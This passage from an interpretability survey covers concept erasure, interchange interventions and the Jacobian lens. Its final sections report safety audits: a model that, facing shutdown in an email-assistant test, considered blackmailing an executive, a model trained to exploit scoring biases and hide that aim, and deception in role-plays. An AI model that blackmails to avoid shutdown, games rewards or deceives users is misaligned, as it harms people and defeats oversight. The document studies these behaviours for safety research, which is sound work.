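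Mackey and colleagues' conclusion that linear components dominate the interpretable content may be too strong. The weekday circle in GPT-2 is closer to a cone, because its strength varies. Every point on a cone lies on a ray through the tip, and therefore in its own tangent space, so the test would count the weekdays as linear. Conversely, a concept with a straight direction but constant strength would end up in the normal part. The test, which Mackey and colleagues call a heuristic, therefore separates concepts by whether their strength varies, which isn't quite the same as separating lines from curves.

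The estimates of the tangent space are also uncertain. In OLMo, the two methods found spaces that overlapped hardly more than random ones would, so at least one of the estimates must be poor.

### Intrinsic dimension across layers

The number of dimensions in the tangent space is the manifold's intrinsic dimension. The TWO-NN method, which Facco and colleagues published in 2017, estimates it from the ratio $\mu$ of the distances to each point's second-nearest and nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly over a small region of a $d$-dimensional manifold, then

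$$P(\mu\le t)=1-t^{-d}\qquad\text{for } t\ge1.$$

The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 for a curve, 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.017 for 40. Estimates of high dimensions therefore depend on very small differences in distance.

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues measured how intrinsic dimension changes across the layers of image-recognition networks, and in 2023 Valeriani and colleagues did the same for large transformers. Recent measurements of language models mostly find that the dimension rises and then falls. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that it grows through the early layers, peaks in the middle or somewhat later, and declines gradually towards the output. This pattern is already visible early in training. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* interprets the rise as the model adding information from the context, and the fall as compression towards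 a prediction. According to *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that activations from the high-dimensional middle layers also transfer best to other tasks and best predict the activations of other models.

Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, found that the dimension rises and falls earlier for function words, such as prepositions and articles, than for words like nouns and verbs. They attribute the changes to words gaining and losing neighbours as the model processes the rest of the sentence.

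If activations are sums of points on manifolds, the intrinsic dimension should equal the number of quantities that can vary at once, not the number of concepts a model can represent. Ten active circles would give a dimension of ten, however many other circles the model has. The measured dimension for GPT-2 peaks at about 22, but the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues used 64 features at a time. If the strengths of those 64 features could vary independently, the dimension would be at least 64. Either the strengths are tied together, as they would be if several features tiled one curve, or the estimates are too low. The second explanation is also plausible, because the number of points needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, and methods based on neighbours tend to underestimate high dimensions when data are sparse.

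## Testing which subspace a model uses

The probes, dictionaries and fitted curves described so far mostly show what one can read from an activation. A probe can find a concept along a direction that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses a concept, researchers change the part of the activation that seems to encode it and check whether the output changes as expected. They can remove the concept, reverse it, or copy in its value from another input.

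### Removing a concept

If a model uses a concept, removing it should harm the predictions that depend on it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ to recognise the concept, then removes that direction from every vector:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

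Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict a property from the representations, removes the classifier's direction from them, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men, the 7,500 most associated with women, and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

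One round is rarely enough, because the classifier's direction usually differs from the direction between the class averages. Suppose the averages differ by $(2,1)$ and the classifier's weights are $(1,0)$. After the projection, the averages still differ by $(0,1)$, which a second classifier can use. Projecting out the direction between the averages instead makes them equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) did this for gender. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

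*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. The "if" direction has a short proof. With a convex loss, replacing each activation with its class average can't increase a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor then gets the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

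Many transformations equalise the averages, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For two classes whose averages differ by $\delta$, its formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. LEACE reads the concept along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ but subtracts along $\delta$, much as the causal inner product needs different vectors for probing and steering.

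To see why this does less damage, suppose an activation is $(a+c,\;a)$, where $a$ is unrelated to the concept and has mean 0 and variance 1, and $c$ is +1 for plural words and −1 for equally common singular ones. The average activations for plural and singular words differ by $(2,0)$. An ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to zero, giving $(0,a)$, while LEACE removes only $c$, giving $(a,a)$. Both make the averages equal, but the mean squared change is 2 for the projection and 1 for LEACE.

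### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE only prevents linear classifiers from detecting the erased concept. Suppose all singular words lie at 0 along some direction, and plural words lie at −1 or 1 equally often. The two groups have the same average, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. A transformer's nonlinear layers could do something similar.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear reading can remain informative if one only needs to rank the inputs. If singular words lie at 0, while plural words lie at −1 three quarters of the time and at 3 otherwise, the averages are again equal, but a randomly chosen singular word has a higher reading than a randomly chosen plural word 75% of the time.

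The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, not to groups within it. In biographies of nurses and surgeons, women might have higher readings than men among the nurses and lower ones among the surgeons. The overall averages for men and women could then be equal, even though gender would still be readable within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced this problem by training each round's classifier on a single randomly chosen profession.

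### Erasing part of speech

*LEACE* shows how much the choice of eraser can affect a conclusion. It compares methods for erasing part of speech, a concept with 18 categories, from BERT, a 2018 Google transformer that predicts masked words from the text on both sides. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions, because the average representations of 18 categories can differ in at most 17.

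Erasing part-of-speech information with INLP harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6, probably because INLP also removed hundreds of other dimensions. Erasing it with LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. Linear probes for part of speech work best in earlier layers, so neither probe accuracy nor the INLP result would have identified layer 11.

After a concept is erased at one layer, later layers may recover it from other token positions. *LEACE* therefore also introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from the input to every layer in turn. Each eraser must be fitted to activations that the earlier erasures have changed. The table gives the resulting prediction loss for several language models, in bits per byte of text. SAL is an older eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features.

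| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace of the same size erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Predictions from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

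The gap between LEACE and the random control is good evidence that these models depend on the directions that encode part of speech. I put less weight on the size of the effect. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a table of token frequencies would, even though a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still get plenty of help from the context. So some of the damage probably comes from losing correlated features, or from activations unlike any the later layers normally receive.

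### Reversing a concept

Researchers can also give a concept the opposite value, instead of deleting it, and check for a specific error. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) does this for grammatical agreement in BERT. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" has to agree with "skater" because it lies outside the relative clause "that the officers love". If BERT uses the clause boundary, making BERT treat the verb as inside the clause should push it towards "are", which agrees with "officers".

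They first ran INLP to find eight perpendicular directions $w_i$ that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside. Let $h_N$ be what remains of the activation $h$ after removing all eight. With each $w_i$ scaled to length 1, the two counterfactual activations are

$$h^{+}=h_N+\alpha\sum_i|w_i\cdot h|\,w_i,\qquad h^{-}=h_N-\alpha\sum_i|w_i\cdot h|\,w_i.$$

All eight classifiers place $h^+$ inside the clause and $h^-$ outside it. The strength $\alpha$ was 4, so the intervention also moved the activation four times as far from each boundary as it was originally. The training sentences used only past-tense verbs, which here have the same form for singular and plural, so the classifiers were unlikely to learn number by mistake.

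Before any intervention, BERT gave the wrong verb form a probability of 8% on average. Replacing the masked verb's activation with $h^+$ raised this by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. Replacing it with $h^-$ lowered the probability by at most 2 points, at layer 6. This change was within the margin of error, but an average of 8% left little room for improvement. In sentences where BERT had originally given the wrong form a higher probability than the correct one, $h^-$ lowered the wrong form's probability by up to 16 points.

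Only interventions in layers 5–8 produced the predicted pattern, although probes could decode the clause boundary accurately at every layer. Interventions on random eight-dimensional subspaces did not reproduce the pattern, nor did interventions on sentences in which both nouns had the same number. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also produced the pattern in other types, but more weakly. These controls are convincing evidence that BERT uses the boundary in its middle layers. The failures in other layers are harder to interpret. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that later nonlinear layers may transform the edited activation in ways a linear analysis can't capture.

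The formula also assumes that a concept has two values on opposite sides of zero along each direction. The formula would make no sense for weekdays, because reversing Monday's position on the circle gives a point halfway between Thursday and Friday.

### Swapping a concept between inputs

A swap, or interchange intervention, runs the model on a base input and a source input, copies part of the source's activation into the base's, and then completes the base run. The copied value comes from a real input, so there is no need to invent an opposite value. Swaps can test a hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows, because the hypothesised algorithm implies a particular answer after each swap. The share of swaps that give this answer is called interchange intervention accuracy.

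Copying individual neurons works only if the concept occupies whole neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which first rotates the activation with a matrix $R$. It then swaps a block of the rotated coordinates and rotates back:

$$h_{\text{new}}=R^\top\big[(I-\Pi)R\,h_{\text{base}}+\Pi R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

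The matrix $\Pi$ keeps the coordinates in the chosen block and sets the others to zero. DAS trains $R$ by gradient descent to make the model's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The model's weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2,$$

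and the answer is "true" if $h_1+h_2>1.8$. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network stores $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately and then combines them. If we take (0, 1) as the base and copy $x_1$ from the source (1, 1), the answer should become "true".

| Activation | $(h_1,h_2)$ | $h_1+h_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | False |
| Source input (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |
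| Base with neuron $h_1$ swapped | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | False |
| Base with first rotated coordinate swapped | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |

Swapping the neuron fails because $h_1$ mixes both inputs. Rotating back by 20 degrees turns the base activation into (0, 1) and the source activation into (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward gives (0.60, 1.28), which produces the correct answer.

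The rotated swap gives the predicted answer for all 16 pairs of base and source inputs. But the neuron swap does so for 15, and a network that always answered "false" would do so for 12. Swapping the wrong neurons can therefore give an accuracy of 94%, so judging a result requires knowing what a poor hypothesis would have scored.

In a larger test, Geiger and colleagues trained a network to look at two pairs of objects and answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did. They hypothesised that the network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The best rotation reached 100% accuracy, compared with 60% for a search over groups of neurons. Within the subspace for "the left pair matches", they found no separate part that identified the first object, so the network seemed to store the relation itself.

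The same check changed how Geiger and colleagues interpreted a subspace in a BERT model trained on logical inference. The subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, so it was more like a pair of words than a stored judgement about whether one implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Before the check, it had appeared to encode that judgement with an accuracy of 100%. These accuracies are for the examples they used to train the rotations, and new examples would be a stricter test.

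DAS assumes that each variable in the algorithm has its own block of dimensions, perpendicular to the other blocks. If two concepts lay 45 degrees apart, like gender and language in the earlier four-word example, no rotation could put them in separate blocks, and swapping one would disturb the other. A block can contain a curve, so a weekday circle needs only a two-dimensional block. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds another block for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

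Researchers also have to choose the size of the block. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each candidate size, keeps the best one, and tests it on swaps held out from training. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead learns the size along with the rotation.

DAS searches for a subspace that produces the desired behaviour, so it may find one even in a model that has no mechanism for that behaviour. Geiger and colleagues tried it on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the matching task. The search failed in small networks, but when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, it found rotations that partly controlled the answers.

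### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can change a trained model's output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad \text{output}=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3=x.$$

The information passes through $h_3$. $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Swapping the component along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, changes the base activation from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, the same as if the input had been 5. The swap uses the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs to change $h_2$, while $h_3$ keeps its old value.

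Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The prompt mentions that Mary and John visited a shop, then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model correctly predicts "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

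They used DAS to find one direction for the name's position inside that feed-forward network and another in the residual stream after the layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the gap between the correct and incorrect names' scores. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the incorrect name, which is the aim of the swap.

| What was swapped | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
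|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part is the component that has no effect on the next step. In the feed-forward network, the next step is an output matrix that maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it discards at least three quarters of the dimensions. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues defined the disconnected part as the component that doesn't affect the queries of the three main name-picking heads. Most of the feed-forward effect depended on the disconnected part, while the residual-stream effect barely did. Makelov and colleagues could still find an effective direction after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random ones.

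Makelov and colleagues found the same problem when they made GPT-2 XL output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This may explain why a popular method for editing facts in a model's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention stops working without the direction's disconnected part.

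### The reply from the DAS researchers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects directions that are clearly right. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. But its direction, $(0,0,1)$, has a component along $(0,-1,2)$, and changes along $(0,-1,2)$ don't affect the output. Removing that component leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Swapping along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears, and the test would classify $h_3$ as an illusion.

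Wu and colleagues argue that the earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, and that there is no reason these should exclude directions the next matrix ignores. They regard subspaces that include such directions as part of how a network represents things, and reject the word "illusion".

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The intervention reduced the score gap by 46.7% but changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas DAS had reached an accuracy of about 85% in a study of the Alpaca model. In their view, DAS failed to find anything in the feed-forward network. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argue that a component can matter without changing the prediction on its own, because several components often contribute to the same signal. Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts, because it trained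 each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only make the model output the source's answer.

I think both sides make a good point. The three-unit example shows that a direction can't be rejected just because its effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. But this doesn't explain the first row of the table, where swapping the whole feed-forward activation, including the DAS direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. If the model normally used that direction to pass on the name's position, one would expect the complete swap to affect the answer at least somewhat in the same way as swapping the direction alone. A possible reply is that the network contains two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that such pairs exist in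 nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components.

In practice, it helps to compare a subspace swap with a swap of the whole component, and to check which later components read the subspace. Swaps in the residual stream are also safer because all earlier updates at a token position pass through it. No second copy of the signal can therefore bypass the intervention at that position, whereas $h_3$ did bypass it in the toy example.

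### Nonlinear maps can fit any algorithm

Some concepts lie on curves, which may be a reason to replace the rotation in DAS with a more flexible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the test is uninformative if the map is unrestricted, because under assumptions they consider reasonable, such a map can align any neural network with any algorithm.

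Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table that assigns each activation the values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map's inverse can return an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, so even perfect interchange accuracy is no evidence about how the network computes.

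Restricting the map to rotations helps prevent this, but it assumes that the network stores its variables in flat, perpendicular subspaces, and even a rotation could partly control a large random network. Without the restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for higher accuracy, a problem they call the nonlinear representation dilemma.

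The dilemma is less severe when independent evidence supports a particular shape. A helix with fixed periods, or a circle fitted to some inputs and tested on others, has far less freedom than an arbitrary map. A swap along such a shape could fail, so a successful swap is informative. But researchers have to choose the shape before seeing the swap results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS among the methods that first propose an algorithm and then search for it in the network. Such a search can't rule out that an algorithm nobody proposed would fit at least as well.

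### Measuring how clean an intervention is

An intervention may change other concepts besides the intended one, and correlations in the data make this hard to detect. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that produces only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%. One verb is always singular and the other always plural, so even after we remove exactly the direction for number, the verb's identity still reveals the number. The erasure therefore fails by the usual standard. To meet that standard, we would have to delete the verb's identity too.

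Their solution is to break the correlation. They combine the part of one activation that lies in the concept's subspace with the remainder of another, independently chosen activation, and measure information using the model's own predictions for these combinations. A good subspace should then meet four criteria:

- **Erasure:** the remainder contains no information about the concept.
- **Encapsulation:** the subspace contains all the information about the concept.
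- **Stability:** the remainder keeps all the other information about the next word.
- **Containment:** the subspace contains no other information.

A single direction found with LEACE held a large share of the information about the grammatical number of English verbs, and removing the direction left other information relatively intact. Guerner and colleagues could control whether two language models produced a singular or plural verb by changing an activation's position along this direction.

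The same approach did not control grammatical gender in French. The models may still use gender but represent it in more dimensions, or in a form that a linear eraser can't isolate.

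## The Jacobian lens: reading activations as words

The causal tests in the last section all start from a concept that someone has chosen, such as grammatical number. A lens instead converts any activation into a ranked list of words, which may include a concept nobody thought to look for.

### From the logit lens to the J-lens

The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to a middle layer's activation $h_\ell$ as if it came from the last layer:

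$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens can work because layers only add to the residual stream, so much of what a middle layer contains is still there at the end. But it assumes all layers share the same coordinates. If later layers read a concept along one direction and write it along another, the logit lens gives the wrong word. Suppose activations have two dimensions, the unembedding vector for "spider" is (0, 1), and the later layers move the first coordinate's value into the second. An activation of (1, 0) then leads the model towards "spider", but the logit lens gives that word a score of zero.

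*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for such changes with derivatives. A small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final-layer activation at position $t$ and every later one. To a first approximation, the effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, then applies the unembedding:

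$$J_\ell=\text{average of}\ \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)},\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, and the average runs over the prompts and over all pairs of positions with $t'\ge t$. In the two-dimensional example, $J_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, which sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and so gives "spider" a score of 1. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

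The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. If the task is to give the opposite of a word, strengthening "small" may make "big" more likely. Over many prompts, such effects should largely average out, leaving an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later. Ten prompts are enough for the J-lens to outperform the logit lens.

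An older correction, the tuned lens, also uses one linear map per layer but trains it to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the J-lens does but shows less of the intermediate reasoning. For a question that the model answers by first identifying Mars, the J-lens readout moves from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as the layers progress. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model, while the logit lens shows meaningless fragments until about 58%. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens recovered the concepts most reliably, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two of the sets.

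Anthropic published three invited reviews of the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why derivatives work better than a map trained by regression. Regression learns whatever tends to accompany a concept, including results that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of making the concept very slightly stronger, a change too small to trigger that further computation.

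### A union of cones

Each token has a J-lens vector at each layer, which is its row of $W_UJ_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors can span the whole activation space, and one could write an activation as a sum of them in endlessly many ways. The J-space therefore includes only sums of a few vectors with non-negative strengths:

$$\sum_{i\in S}a_iv_i,\qquad a_i\ge0,\quad |S|\le k,$$

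where $k$ is usually at most 25. For a fixed set $S$, the possible sums form a cone, and the J-space is the union of the cones for every possible $S$.

The J-space isn't a subspace, because the sum of two of its points can lie outside it. If the J-lens vectors were the three axes of ordinary space and $k$ were 2, the J-space would consist of three quarter-planes, like a floor and two walls that meet in a corner. It would contain (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1, 1). It would also exclude (−1, 0, 0), because strengths can't be negative.

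An SAE assumes the same kind of sum, except that here every dictionary vector comes with a word attached. The J-lens vectors may be a small, labelled subset of the features that a model stores in superposition. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, about 25 J-lens vectors typically contributed more to reconstructing an activation than random vectors would. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors explained, so most of an activation lies outside the J-space.

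### Swaps in lens coordinates

Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared prominently in the J-lens readout just before the answer. When they replaced soccer with rugby in the activations, Claude answered "Rugby".

To make such a swap, they put the two J-lens vectors into a matrix $V=[v_s\;\,v_t]$ and compute

$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

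Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The pseudoinverse is needed because J-lens vectors generally aren't perpendicular, so dot products wouldn't give the right coordinates. For example, if $v_s=(1,0,0)$, $v_t=(0.6,0.8,0)$ and $h=3v_s+v_t+(0,0,2)=(3.6,0.8,2)$, the dot products of $h$ with the two vectors are 3.6 and 2.8, but the pseudoinverse gives the correct coordinates, 3 and 1. Swapping these changes the activation to $v_s+3v_t+(0,0,2)=(2.8,2.4,2)$ and leaves its third entry the same.

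DAS trains its subspace to produce the predicted answers after a swap. The J-lens vectors come from ordinary text and don't depend on the task, so there is less risk that the search for them created the effect. But vectors defined by their influence on words are to be expected to change a word, so it is more interesting to compare them with other directions that encode the same concept.

For this comparison, the researchers recorded the activation after "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then repeated the item-naming experiment with each part, after scaling all the changes to the same size.

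The researchers ran a similar test on questions that need an intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify a spider before it can answer 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt. For 90 such questions, they estimated each intermediate concept's vector from other prompts that implied the concept, then split the vector in the same way. The J-space part of these vectors typically held 10–15% of the variance.

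| What was swapped | New item among the top five outputs | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

A part with 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so equal scaling enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The first column therefore shows that Claude's answer is much more sensitive to the J-space directions, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size. In the last row, most of the remainder's effect disappears when the remainder can't change the J-space, so later layers apparently convert some of it into J-space content before using it.

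### Steps in silent reasoning

Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer. This counts against a possible objection to the spider experiment, that the "spider" vector might already contain some of the answer, 8. If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth. The intermediate results of longer calculations also appear in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the value 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42 about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

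The J-space also responds to instructions. When Claude copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the readout. A concept appeared less often when Claude was told to ignore it than when Claude was told to focus on it, but more often than when it wasn't mentioned. Such instructions seem to have little effect on the rest of the activation. Telling Claude to imagine that JavaScript code was Python raised "python" in the readout. It barely changed the output of a Python probe from which the researchers had removed the J-space part, although real Python code did change that output.

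Swapping the J-space vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. This shows that editing one direction is enough to change several answers, but not that those answers all depend on one shared representation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that a single edit could not have changed several answers if Claude kept separate copies of the country for different types of question, but this doesn't quite follow. Suppose there were four copies, along perpendicular directions $u_1$ to $u_4$, and each made the word "France" more likely. Because the J-lens averages over contexts, its vector for "France" could point along $u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4$, and a single swap would then replace all four copies.

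The swaps also worked much better for some concepts than for others. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that single-word vectors don't match. The helices and circles described earlier are one such form, though nobody has shown that they explain these failures.

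### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Claude can use a quantity without putting it in the J-space, and bring it in when a question requires it. One example is the character count of a line, which forms a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke lines at about the right place, but no counts appeared in the J-lens readout. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was instead asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

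When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task, but replacing it with "French" affected only some tasks. After the replacement, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A word can therefore appear in the readout even when the current task doesn't depend on it.

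In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words Claude was about to say. When the range was widest, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and translation and sonnet writing fell below the level of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. Anthropic describes the model as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That is too sweeping, because the model still did about as well as usual on a broad multiple-choice exam.

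### Looking for unstated motives

Auditors try to find out why a model behaves as it does, including whether it might be behaving well only because it suspects a test. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found out that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Before Claude had written anything, the Jacobian lens readout contained "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

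The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". Claude stated that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The increase in blackmail suggests that recognising the test had contributed to Claude's good behaviour. But removing these vectors also makes Claude less likely to write the words, and a model that doesn't write "this is a test" may go on to reason differently, so the experiment can't fully separate a silent belief from its effect on the written reasoning.

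Another test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" were among the Jacobian lens's top 25 words even after unrelated questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model or with the logit lens. Such narrow training may make the concepts it targets unusually active, so a motive that arose in ordinary training could be harder to detect.

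The researchers also gave J-lens readouts to an AI agent that checked 18 claims about Claude's reasoning in six transcripts. On four transcripts, the agent did about as well as one using a natural-language autoencoder, a more resource-intensive method that describes activations in sentences. It did clearly worse on the other two. In one of these, Claude had answered an English message in Russian, and the agent had to check the claim that Claude took the user for a Russian speaker from the start. The J-lens showed no specifically Russian words before the message mentioned vodka. The comparison favours the autoencoder, because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used it.

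### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then training it to reflect differently when asked should also change how it acts when it isn't asked. To test this with counterfactual reflection training, researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks, stopped it partway through each and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Claude answered with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution in its context. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model only on its reflections, not on its actions in the tasks.

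The model was tested without being asked to reflect. When it summarised an agent's progress in 27 transcripts where the agent had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had also become more common in the J-lens readouts.

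To see whether those words mattered, the researchers removed the vectors for a list of ethics-related words from both the original and the retrained model.

| Test | Original model | Retrained | Original, vectors removed | Retrained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the vectors closed about five sixths of the gap between the models. On the second, it closed only about a quarter, because the original model got worse too. The training clearly changed behaviour on both tests, but only the first strongly supports the J-space explanation.

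### Phrases, early layers and noise

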